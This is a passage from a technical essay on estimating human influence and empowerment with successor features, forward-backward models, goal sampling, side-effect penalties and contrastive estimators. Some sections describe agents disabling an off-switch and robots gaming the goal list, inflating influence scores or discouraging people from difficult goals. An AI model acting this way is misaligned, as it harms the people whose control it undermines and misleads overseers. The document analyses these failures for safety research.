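loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

- ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance between the new task's weights and those of task j, which the agent has already solved. Only the nearest solved task counts, and the distance is zero if the new task is one of them.
- φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. It converts a difference in weights into the largest difference in reward that a single step could produce.
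- ε is the largest error in the estimated values of the library's policies.
- 2/(1 − γ) adds these errors up over the future. It is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose φ_max is 1, the nearest task is 0.1 away, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.9. The loss is then at most 20 × 0.15 = 3. If the weights have length 1, no policy can have a value above 10, so this guarantee is loose. As an error bar on a measure of influence, it would often be wider than the differences one wants to detect.

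The experimental results look better than the guarantee. In one experiment, an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in four rooms over 250 tasks. A new task began every 20,000 steps and changed the rewards for the three kinds of object. Successor features with the library rule achieved more than twice the average return of an earlier method that reused old policies, and that method achieved roughly twice the return of ordinary Q-learning.

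In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions and also improved at eight others. The agent's twelve features were the negative distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already given it what it needed to describe the test tasks, which nobody can do for every goal a person might have.

### Making the policy an input

A library can also miss good policies. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, give the example of a traveller in a new city. One place has the best coffee, with features (1, 0), and another has the best food, with features (0, 1). Five others offer some of both, but finding them requires research, which subtracts a small amount c from each feature. If the library contains only the best policy for coffee and the best policy for food, neither does the research. For a traveller who wants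 both equally, with w = (0.71, 0.71), the library is worth 0.71. The best possible policy does the research and then visits a place with features (0.71, 0.71), so it is worth 1 − 1.41c.

Borsa and colleagues replace the library with one network, ψ(s,a,z), in which z describes the policy. Conveniently, z is the weight vector of the task which that policy solves best. The value of this policy for a different task w is then

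Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w.

Setting z = w gives a universal value function, a connection that *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also notes. Keeping z and w separate lets us evaluate a task under any set of candidate policies and take the best. It also lets the network learn about policies that no agent has followed, since each recorded step can update ψ for many values of z. In the traveller example, the network came close to the best return on mixed preferences after training on data from only the two pure tasks, with randomly chosen values of z.

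Including z = w among the candidates reduces the distance term in the loss bound to zero, but the network may be inaccurate there. Borsa and colleagues saw this in a simulated 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, and then faced new combinations, some with penalties. Networks that used the structure of the reward did considerably better than ordinary universal value functions. Using the four training policies as candidates worked better than using only the new task's own policy (z = w), and adding that policy to the four sometimes made the results worse. When training covered a wider range of z, the new task's own policy did nearly as well as the four training policies.

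A new goal's value can also be predicted without features. In *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) trained a separate agent for a million steps on each of many tasks, then trained a network to produce a complete value function and policy from a task's parameters. The network often recovered nearly full performance on tasks it had not seen. However, the tasks in the reward experiments differed only in the desired speed, so most of the new tasks lay between training tasks. The method also requires solving all the training tasks first.

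### Learning the features as well

Successor features still need someone to supply the features, or a separate method to learn them. If any single state can be a goal, they need one feature per state. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) instead trains two networks together, F (forward) and B (backward), each of which outputs d numbers. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as an advantage that this method needs no extra training objective for the features.

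The method works as follows:

1. Factorise the table of visits. Train F and B so that M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′), where M counts visits under policy z and ρ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the training data.
2. Define the policies. Policy z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.
3. Turn a reward into a z. Average r(s′)B(s′) over the training data, and call the result z_r.
4. Read off the value of each action, F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, and follow policy z_r.

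For any z, the value of policy z for reward r is the sum of M(s,a,s′)r(s′) over all s′, which the factorisation turns into F(s,a,z)·z_r. When z = z_r, the policy chooses the action that maximises this value in each state. A policy that already takes the best action according to its own values cannot be improved, so it is optimal.

At the junction, suppose the two ends are equally common in the data, and count only the arrival. Two numbers per list are enough:

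- B(left end) = (1, 0) and B(right end) = (0, 1);
- F(go left) = (2, 0) and F(go right) = (0, 2).

For a reward of 0.2 on the left and 0.7 on the right, z_r is half of (0.2, 0.7), or (0.1, 0.35). The values are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for going left and 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 for going right, which match the rewards.

The order of averaging matters here too. The goals "left" and "right" have z = (0.5, 0) and z = (0, 0.5). The best action for each goal is worth 1, so the average is 1. Averaging the two vectors first gives (0.25, 0.25), for which both actions are worth 0.5 and neither is better. A dot-product universal value function allows the vectors to be averaged first because its values already assume the best response to each goal and its state embedding is the same for all goals. Here F depends on z, so estimating influence requires a separate evaluation for each sampled goal.

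Training needs no rewards. It follows the same pattern as Blier and Ollivier's unbiased correction, except that each update also uses a random z to set the policy. Every step reaches some state, so all the data is useful.

A user can then combine goals in ways that were not part of training. To reach g while avoiding h, Touati and Ollivier use B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets the size of the penalty. To reach the nearer of two places, they add the two B vectors. They also drop the factor ρ for single-state goals. As with Blier and Ollivier's densities, someone measuring influence has to restore this factor. Without it, z = B(left end) gives a value of 2 at the junction instead of 1.

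The method was tested on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man. Performance rose with d, and at the best d the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. In Ms. Pac-Man it learned faster than deep Q-learning with hindsight replay, and deep Q-learning failed completely without that replay. These comparisons covered only reaching goals. Touati and Ollivier also show examples of successful routes for avoiding forbidden places or choosing the nearer of two goals, but they don't report success rates for these tasks.

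### How many numbers are enough?

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact factorisation exists if d is at least the number of states times the number of actions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that no smaller d is enough. An exact factorisation for thirty switches, with one action for flipping each, therefore needs about 32 billion numbers per list. Touati and Ollivier used around 100 numbers per list for navigation from game images.

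Far fewer numbers can be enough if one only wants good behaviour. For a ring of squares, Touati and Ollivier construct F and B with d = 2 that give the best route to every square. The product of F and B is the cosine of the angle between the next square and the goal, which is highest for the move that brings the agent closer. But this product is a poor estimate of influence. On a ring of eight squares with γ = 0.9, the opposite square is four steps away and has an attainment probability of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, while the construction gives −0.71.

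When d is too small, the method values only part of the reward. Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." The same happens with successor features when a reward lies outside their span, meaning that no weighted sum of the features reproduces it. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the standard regression reproduces a reward exactly if it lies in the span. Otherwise, the regression finds the closest reward the features can express, called the projection, and the agent pursues that.

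In the heating example, suppose all four combinations of temperature and wall colour are equally common in the data. The features are a constant and an indicator for warmth. Then:

- "Warm" lies in the span, so its projection is exact.
- "Blue" has the projection 0.5 in every state. No action seems to help or harm it.
- "Warm and blue" has the projection 0.5 in both warm states and 0 in both cold ones. The agent heats the room and ignores the wall.

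The projection depends on the data as well as the features. If nine out of ten warm rooms in the data were blue, but only one in ten cold rooms was, the projection of "blue" would be 0.9 in warm rooms and 0.1 in cold ones. Turning up the heating would then seem to help turn a wall blue. Errors like this can also change which variables seem to matter most.

In Touati and Ollivier's maze, the approximation lost local detail in the reward. With d = 25, the map of values was blurred and the agent often stopped right next to its goal. The map was much sharper with d = 75. Touati and Ollivier expect this because a low-rank approximation keeps long-range patterns first. Losing local detail could matter a lot for influence, since the states on either side of a locked door can be neighbours.

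Under their error bound, the policy for reward r loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward if the factorisation is wrong by at most ε on average for every starting point. But a small d doesn't guarantee a small ε. Zheng and colleagues prove that whenever d is below the exact requirement, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards, and a larger network doesn't remove it.

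A more promising remedy is to restrict the goals. If people's goals depend only on temperature and wall colour, B can take just those two variables as input, while F still takes the whole state. The method then has to predict only the future temperature and colour, and it can estimate the value of any goal defined by the two, including "warm and blue". But someone has to decide in advance which variables people could care about, and the method can't evaluate goals that depend on anything else.

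### How well do zero-shot methods perform?

This problem is usually called zero-shot reinforcement learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which an agent trains on a fixed dataset without rewards, as in OGBench, then receives a reward function and must act well without further training. Performance depends heavily on the method. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), average scores for making a simulated walker run ranged from 38 to 388.

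Zheng and colleagues found that published results on the same benchmarks were inconsistent, so they implemented seven methods from scratch, including their own, and gave them the same settings where possible. They used OGBench and a second benchmark, ExORL, which tests whether simulated bodies can perform various movements. The table gives average scores for four of the methods. ICVF and HILP learn a kind of distance to goals, and FB is the forward-backward method.

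| Task group | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| ExORL cheetah | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| ExORL quadruped | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| ExORL robot arm | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| OGBench large ant maze | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| OGBench single cube | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| OGBench scene | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |

No method is best everywhere. One-step FB, which Zheng and colleagues propose, scored 1.4 times as much as FB on average across ten task groups, although they give the average gain as 24 per cent in their abstract. The quadruped and the robot arm account for much of the higher figure, and the median ratio is closer to 1.3.

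The OGBench rows matter more for influence, because goals there usually give a reward in only a few states. FB nearly failed on the single-cube task. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such a reward gives one-step FB too little information, because z then comes from a single B vector, whereas HILP and ICVF learn distances to goals directly.

They also tested FB in a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. It had not converged after 100,000 training steps. They attribute this to a circular dependency. F describes the visits under a policy and also defines that policy, so the target changes during training. The usual proof of convergence doesn't apply, and whether the algorithm converges stably is an open problem.

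One-step FB avoids this circularity by learning the visits under the dataset's behaviour, which never changes. In the same small world, its errors fell below one in a million. But its values are for a fixed policy, so averaging them over goals gives the same uninformative answer as in the junction example. Picking the best first action for each goal before averaging accounts for only one choice. Suppose a person faces three forks in a row, leading to eight equally likely goals, and people in the dataset turned each way half the time. The estimated probability of reaching the goal is 1/8 under the fixed policy and 1/4 with the best first action, but a person who turns correctly at every fork reaches it with probability 1. A method can therefore converge better and score higher on a benchmark while giving a much worse estimate of influence.

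### Behavioural foundation models

Several groups have scaled these methods up. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without a specific task and approximates the best policy for a reward it receives later. Much of this work concerns humanoid bodies, and it often uses forward-backward representations. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still describes the same method for turning a reward into z.

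*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) adds a dataset of recorded movements to the training, to steer the policies towards useful behaviour. The resulting model controls a simulated humanoid. A user can give it a movement to imitate, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise without training it further. Its developers report that it is competitive with methods trained for each specific task, and that its movements look human. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) calls the model Motivo.

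*BFM-Zero* (2025) moves from simulation to a physical humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints and accepts the same three kinds of instruction. When the z calculated from a task's reward works badly, the system tries other values of z and keeps the ones that work better, without retraining the networks.

A similar search over z could improve estimates of influence. Touati and Ollivier prove that, with an exact factorisation, the optimal value for a reward is the maximum of F(s,a,z)·z_r over all z. If another z gives a higher value than z_r, then either z_r does not give the best policy or F is wrong for one of the two. Running both policies would show which is the case, at least for a robot.

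*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) also points out that estimating visits accurately for every policy takes a large number of observed steps. Its method trains several copies of F and sends the agent to places where their estimates differ. Recorded human behaviour doesn't allow this kind of exploration, but the differences could still show which goals have the least reliable value estimates.

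## Which goals should be sampled, and how many?

The methods described so far return the value of a goal that has already been picked. An estimate of influence averages many such values, so the rule for picking goals and the network are both part of the estimator. Drawing more goals doesn't correct for a bad rule.

### The arithmetic of sampling

If the value of every sampled goal is known exactly, the standard error of the mean attainment probability is at most 0.5/√n for n goals drawn independently from p(g). This bound is 0.025 for 400 goals and 0.005 for 10,000.

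A sample of 400 can easily miss a rare goal. If a goal has weight 0.001, the chance that it never comes up is 0.999^400, or about 0.67. This does little harm to the weighted mean, since the goal can add at most 0.001 to it. Missing rare goals matters more when estimating the importance of a variable that only those goals depend on. Suppose a door lock matters only to goals with a total weight of 0.01, and losing control of it lowers their attainment probability from 0.9 to 0.5. The weighted mean then falls by 0.004, which is the lock's importance. Estimating the averages with and without control of the lock from separate samples of 400 goals can give their difference a standard error as high as 0.035, almost nine times the importance. Using the same 400 goals for both averages reduces the standard error to 0.002, because every goal that doesn't involve the lock cancels out. Even then, about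 2 per cent of samples contain no lock goals.

Importance sampling can be used to sample rare goals more often. It draws goals from another distribution q(g) and multiplies each value by p(g)/q(g), which keeps the estimated average unbiased. If half the draws are lock goals, each counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a normal draw, and the standard error of the lock's importance falls to 0.0002. However, estimates for the other goals become noisier.

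The method gives poor estimates when q is far too small for a goal that has a lot of weight. Suppose a goal is certain to be attained, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001. Each draw of this goal is weighted by p/q = 100, so a single hit in 400 draws adds 0.25 to the average, when the correct amount is 0.1. Two thirds of such samples never draw the goal, so it adds nothing to their averages. The amount added is correct on average across samples, but in any one sample it is either 0 or at least 0.25.

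### Why the logarithm comes out too low

Individual power has a further problem because it is the logarithm of a sum over goals. The obvious estimate averages C(s,g)^ζ over the sampled goals, multiplies by the number of goals and takes the logarithm. Although the average is unbiased, the final estimate tends to be too low. The logarithm flattens as it rises, so an average that is too high raises the result by less than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

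Suppose there are 1,024 goals, half with an attainment probability of 1 and half with 0.5, and ζ = 2. The squared probabilities average 0.625, so the true power is log₂ 640, or 9.32 bits. Someone who samples two goals will estimate 10 bits a quarter of the time, 9.32 bits half the time and 8 bits a quarter of the time, which averages 9.16 bits.

With 400 sampled goals, the bias in this example is below 0.001 bits, but it can be larger. Suppose a person can attain one goal in a hundred for certain and none of the others. A sample of 400 contains four attainable goals on average. About 2 per cent of samples contain none, which gives an estimated power of minus infinity, and the rest underestimate the person's power by about 0.16 bits on average. So the bias is worst for the people with the least power, for whom a monitor most needs accurate estimates.

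Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, which keeps the full sum at 1 or more, but a random sample can still leave that goal out. The learning algorithm in their earlier paper handles this better by training a function to predict the sum. For each sampled goal g, it moves the prediction towards the number of goals times C(s,g)^ζ. It takes the logarithm afterwards, so only the noise left in the learned sum can bias the result.

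### Five random goals, or just one

Some experiments have got by with far fewer than 400 goals. They come from attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects. The agent has its main reward and a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand in for other things it might have to do later. Let Q_i(s,a) be the best value it could still obtain for auxiliary reward i after taking action a. The agent pays a penalty of

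λ × Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s,nothing),

where "nothing" means doing nothing for one step and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested an agent with random auxiliary rewards in five small gridworlds. In one, the short route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. In another, the short route runs into a person pacing back and forth. Each auxiliary reward gave every state an independent random number between 0 and 1. There were 30 of these rewards by default, and the agent learned their values over 6,000 episodes.

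An ordinary learner caused the side effect in three of the five worlds. The penalised learner failed only in the world with an off-switch, which it disabled. A version that could also plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five. Turner and colleagues then varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough. They argue that the values of different rewards must be correlated, because otherwise it would take an enormous number of random draws to find a reward that discouraged side effects.

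A simplified calculation shows that five random rewards can be enough to detect a large loss, but are too few to measure a small one. Suppose an action cuts the agent off from half the states in which it could have settled. A random reward has its best state in the lost half with probability 1/2, so the chance that all five rewards miss the loss is 1/32. If the action cuts off only one state in a hundred, all five miss it 95 per cent of the time.

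Random numbers for every state were no use in SafeLife, with its billions of states, because learning their values would have taken far too much experience. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward there, made without any knowledge of the task:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to squeeze each view into one number.
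3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and a second network spends a million steps learning its values.
4. The agent trains on the real task for another 3.9 million steps in the standard set-up, with the penalty rising gradually.

The side-effect score measures how much the fragile green patterns at the end of a game differ from what they would have been without the agent. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

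| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The source of the reward made some difference. A random weighting of the pixels, with no autoencoder, did not help on the red-cell task but cut side effects by 48 per cent on the last task. Increasing the number of rewards to four or eight made results worse, although in the gridworlds more rewards had meant fewer side effects. Turner and colleagues do not explain this, but they found that rewards built from richer encodings were harder to learn. Badly learned values may therefore be part of the reason, since extra goals reduce sampling error only if their values are reasonably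 accurate.

They also prove a bound that helps explain why the choice of reward can matter so little. If the agent can move between two states with certainty, in at most k steps each way, the states' values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and k = 3, the difference is at most 2.9 out of a possible 33. Anything the agent can quickly undo therefore has little effect on attainable value, whatever the goal.

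### Why this doesn't measure human influence

The experiments don't show that one arbitrary goal is enough to estimate a person's influence. The values in the penalty are the agent's own. Heitzig and Potham also raise this objection. A robot that locks someone out of the kitchen and keeps the key can still do almost everything it could do before, so it incurs almost no penalty.

The penalty also treats gains and losses alike. This makes sense for an agent, because a variant that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test. Avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do, so that variant didn't penalise it. But for a person, gaining an ability and losing one are opposite effects, as when someone is given a key or has one taken away.

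The tests also required only that the penalty make the harmful action less attractive than a harmless one. Nobody checked whether the size of the penalty matched the size of a loss. SafeLife has green cells but no people, so it could not test for harm to people. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) expresses the hope that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

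Sampling random rewards also cannot show which losses matter more. In the house with the unreliable app, if each combination of temperature and wall colour gets an independent random reward, the heating and the paint come out equally important on average, because only their names distinguish the two variables. Under the original weights, the heating matters nine times as much. Sampling more random rewards would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

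### Lamps and rewordings

Making every state a goal brings back plain state counting, even though the choice looks neutral. Suppose a person can bring about any of k final states with certainty, which gives them log₂ k bits of individual power. Adding a lamp that they can switch on or off, but that nobody cares about, doubles the number of states and therefore the number of goals, so the person gains one bit.

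If the lamp instead flickers on and off at random, there are still 2k goals, but each has an attainment probability of 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2k × 1/4 = k/2, so the person loses one bit. Twenty such lamps would remove 20 bits. With equal weight on every state, a single flickering lamp also halves the weighted mean from 1 to 0.5.

The lamps could also have been in the house all along, but missing from the model until someone made it more detailed. Heitzig and Potham reject single-state goals in their earlier paper partly for this reason, saying that a set of such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". Goals that are sets of states avoid the problem. "The room is warm" includes states with the lamp on and states with it off, so adding the lamp to the model doesn't change the goal.

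But someone then has to write the list of sets. Heitzig and Potham point out in the later paper that some goals come in many more variants than others, and some are much broader, so a separate list leaves room for mistakes and manipulation. They therefore consider single-state goals after all. I think the earlier objection is more serious, because people can at least inspect a list of goals, while the division of the world into states may be hidden inside a learned model.

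The simplest flaw in a list of goals is repetition. In the house example, losing either the heating or the wall colour lowers individual power by 0.61 bits. If the list contains each wall goal in ten different wordings, losing the heating lowers it by 0.09 bits and losing the wall colour lowers it by 1.43. Weighting fixes this if the ten wordings share the original goal's weight. The weighted mean then gives 0.36 for the heating and 0.04 for the wall colour, as before.

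### Where the goals could come from

Turner and colleagues' results show that random rewards need no data about people. They also suggest replacing these rewards with a few goals related to the agent's work. For example, a factory robot could first learn to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use the three learned values in its penalty. They offer this as speculation and did not test it.

Goals can also be sampled from states that people have actually visited, as hindsight replay already does for its training goals. But people visit only the states they can reach. If the heating has been stuck on cold since the records began, every recorded room is cold, so every sampled temperature goal is "cold" and the person attains all of them. The broken heating then seems to do no harm. Skew-Fit, a 2020 method mentioned by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, shifts the goal distribution towards rarely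 visited states, which would help only with rooms that had been warm at least once.

Logs of the goals people attempted would be better, because they can include failed attempts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the goal distribution to be the frequency of each goal across many recorded interactions. Each interaction must be labelled with its goal, and the logs still leave out goals that people have given up on.

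Language models could supply goals that nobody in the data has pursued. Heitzig and Potham expect simple goals, defined as sets of states, to be easier to extract from what these models have learned about the world and human aims. This would rely on statistics about people in general instead of data about one person. They propose the idea without testing it. A language model asked for a thousand goals may well produce many rewordings of the same few, which would need to be merged or weighted before summing over the list. How often a goal appears in text may also not reflect how many people hold it.

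### Gaming the list

The choice of goals becomes riskier once a system tries to maximise the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal attainment can game the choice of its own goal family. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural fix. Heitzig and Potham similarly worry that "convenient" goal sets lead to "wishful thinking".

Different changes to the list of goals can inflate each aggregate without giving a person any more control over the house. The person who has lost the heating control has a weighted mean of 0.54 and an individual power of 1.08 bits. Deleting the two temperature goals and rescaling the remaining weights raises the mean to 0.9. Deleting goals cannot raise individual power, but adding easy ones can, and listing each wall goal in ten wordings raises it to 4.06 bits.

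If the goals are sampled from recent behaviour, a robot can influence the sample without access to the list of goals. It can discourage people from attempting difficult things, and those goals will gradually drop out of the data. In their analysis, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the goal distribution before the interaction starts and make it independent of the robot's policy. An estimator could do the same, although a fixed distribution goes out of date as people's goals really change.

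Checking how much an answer depends on the distribution also takes little computation. Once we have estimated the values of the sampled goals, we can use importance weights to recompute the average for any other distribution over the same goals, without estimating any new values. In the house, if w is the total weight on the two temperature goals, the importance of the heating is 0.4w and that of the wall colour is 0.4(1 − w), so the heating matters more whenever w is greater than one half.

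## How do contrastive estimators measure a person's influence without guessing their reward?

Empowerment needs no list of goals, but calculating it exactly requires the probabilities of all possible futures. A contrastive estimator avoids calculating these probabilities. It is given one action and several futures, and learns to pick out the one that actually followed the action. To do this well, it has to learn how much more likely the action makes each future, which is the only ratio needed to calculate mutual information.

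### Picking the true future out of four

Suppose the app that controls the house has four preset buttons, one for each combination of temperature and wall colour. A button produces its own combination with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. People press all four buttons equally often, so each combination makes up a quarter of the records.

Training uses a batch of four recorded pairs, each consisting of a button x and the combination y that followed. The network gives a score f(x,y) to all 16 pairings of a button with an outcome, including the 12 that never happened. The InfoNCE loss for pair i is

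loss = −log [ exp f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ,yⱼ) ], with the sum over the four outcomes in the batch.

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true outcome. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and log 4 if the network assigns equal probability to all four outcomes.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible scores. One of the four outcomes came from p(y|x), the distribution of what follows this button, and the other three came from p(y), the distribution of outcomes in general. If outcome j is the true one, the probability of seeing these four outcomes is p(yⱼ|x) times p(y) for each of the others. Dividing by p(y) for all four leaves the ratio p(yⱼ|x)/p(yⱼ). The correct probability for outcome j is therefore its own ratio divided by the sum of the four ratios, and the network produces exactly this when

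f(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y) + c.

In the example, the ratio is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for a button's own combination and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for any other. If each button in the batch produced its own combination, the values of exp f with c = 0 are:

| Button | Warm, blue | Warm, white | Cold, blue | Cold, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, blue | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Warm, white | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
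| Cold, blue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Cold, white | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Each row adds up to 4, so the network gives the true outcome a probability of 2.8/4 = 0.7, which is correct. Adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the loss can't determine c. *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2021) derives the same scores, again with an unknown constant, from a lower bound on mutual information.

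The constant could differ from row to row. To prevent this, a symmetrised version of the loss also trains the network to pick the true button for each outcome, which compares scores down the columns. Together, the two tasks allow only a single constant for the whole table.

### Using the scores to reach goals

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of training into a method for reaching goals. In this method, x is a state and an action, and y is a later state from the same recording. The number of steps between them is random, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t for t steps, so shorter gaps are more likely than longer ones. The probability that y is state g is (1 − γ) times the discounted number of visits to g. In the example of Dayan's table, the walk from the hall has 8.1 discounted visits to the attic, so with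 γ = 0.9 the probability that y is the attic is 0.81. A contrastive estimator therefore learns the successor representation, divided by how common each state is in the data.

The main version uses a simpler loss than InfoNCE. The network classifies each pair separately as true or mismatched, which fixes the constant at zero, so exp f is exactly p(g|s,a)/p(g). The score is a dot product, φ(s,a)·ψ(g), as in the two-stream design for universal value functions. To pursue g, the agent takes the action with the highest score, which doesn't require computing p(g) because p(g) is the same for every action.

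One could also try to learn the probability of each future directly. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested this, it did best of all the methods in a small maze where the goal was a pair of coordinates, but much worse with camera images. On two image tasks, in which a robot arm had to push an object or move it between bins, contrastive learning succeeded in under half of the attempts, and the other methods made no progress. In mazes with a fixed dataset, contrastive learning beat every other method in five of six tasks. In the two largest mazes it reached 49 and 54 per cent, compared with 40 and 48 per cent for IQL, a bootstrapping method.

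Researchers are still developing the approach. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses the symmetrised InfoNCE loss and scores a pair by the distance between its two embeddings. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) also builds on scores learned without the Bellman equation.

These scores describe the behaviour that produced the data. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the recordings mix attempts at many different goals, so the learned value is for the average of those policies, not for a person trying to reach g. One-step FB has the same limitation. At the three forks in a row, both methods would underestimate someone who turns correctly every time.

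A robot can partly make up for this by acting on its scores, recording what happens and training again. A fixed set of human recordings allows only one such improvement, and even the proof of that one requires discarding recordings whose probability depends strongly on the agent's goal. Eysenbach and colleagues found that discarding them can hurt performance, so they kept them in their main experiments.

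### A high ratio can go with a low probability

The ratio doesn't measure attainability, because it can be higher for a goal that the action is less likely to reach. Suppose an action leads to one goal with probability 0.01, and that goal is reached in 0.001 of all recorded futures. Its ratio is 10. The same action leads to another goal with probability 0.9, but that goal is reached in half of all recorded futures, so its ratio is only 1.8.

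As with Blier and Ollivier's densities, the mistake matters only when one averages over goals. If the two goals have equal weight, their mean probability is 0.455, but their mean ratio is 5.9, nearly all of which comes from the goal the person will probably miss. Weighting each state by its base rate is worse still, because

Σ p(g) × p(g|s,a)/p(g) = Σ p(g|s,a) = 1.

The answer is 1 for every state and action, so the measure would give a prisoner and a millionaire the same influence. As before, multiplying by the base rate would fix this, but contrastive learning was meant to avoid having to estimate base rates for images or other complex states.

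The ratio is, however, what we need for mutual information, which is the average of log [p(y|x)/p(y)] over the pairs that occur, so rare futures count only as often as they happen. For the preset buttons, mutual information is 0.7 × log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.4, or 0.64 bits.

### Separating the person's action from everything else

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used these ratios to train an assistant. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), rewards the assistant for increasing the person's effective empowerment. Effective empowerment at each moment is the mutual information between the person's current action and a future state, given the present state. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time, so it is rewarded for helping the person reach situations in which their later actions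 will also matter.

A score for state, action and future isn't enough for this, because most of it usually reflects the state. Suppose the records come from 250 houses like the one above, all equally common, so each combination in each house makes up 0.001 of all futures. Someone in one of these houses presses "warm, blue" and gets it. The score is log₂ (0.7/0.001) = 9.45 bits, but nearly all of that comes from knowing which house they are in. To isolate the action, Myers and colleagues train three networks that each produce a list of numbers:

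- φ(s, a_R, a_H) takes the state, the robot's action and the human's action;
- φ′(s, a_R) takes the state and the robot's action only;
- ψ(g) takes a future state.

They train φ against ψ with one symmetrised InfoNCE loss and φ′ against ψ with another. With perfect training, the two scores are

φ·ψ = log p(g|s, a_R, a_H) − log p(g) − log C₁,

φ′·ψ = log p(g|s, a_R) − log p(g) − log C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the unknown constants. Subtracting removes the base rate p(g) and leaves

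(φ − φ′)·ψ = log [ p(g|s, a_R, a_H) / p(g|s, a_R) ] + log (C₂/C₁).

In the example, the score without the person's action is log₂ (0.25/0.001) = 7.97 bits. The button press therefore raised the log-probability of this outcome by 9.45 − 7.97, or about 1.49 bits. If the button fails and another combination appears, the difference is −1.32 bits. The average over successes and failures is again 0.64 bits, but it no longer includes the information about which house it is.

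Training repeats the following steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the system stores what they did and what happened.
2. The system draws state-action pairs and later states from these records and updates φ, φ′ and ψ.
3. It gives the assistant a reward of (φ − φ′)·ψ(g), where g is a future state, and updates the assistant's policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

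This loop doesn't use the person's goal. The method also doesn't need a model of how people make decisions, though it does need to observe their actions.

The reward for a single step is noisy because it depends on which future g the system happens to draw. Myers and colleagues derived a formula that averages over all futures, assuming that the numbers in ψ follow a normal distribution, but the formula worked less well in practice. When they left the assistant's action out of the networks, as the theory allows, the assistant learned less well, especially in harder tasks. An assistant that maximised only the person's immediate empowerment did far worse than one that planned ahead.

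### Do the constants cancel?

The base rate cancels, but log (C₂/C₁) remains in every reward. Myers and colleagues argue that this term doesn't change which assistant policy is best. That is true in their setting if training is perfect and episodes never end, because a constant k added to every reward then raises the total by k/(1 − γ) whatever the assistant does.

The symmetrised loss they chose prevents C₁ from varying with the state and the actions at the optimum. If they had compared scores only along the rows, C₁ could have varied, and the assistant could have earned reward by steering towards situations where this extra term is higher, without increasing anyone's influence. A partly trained network can still have errors that vary in the same way.

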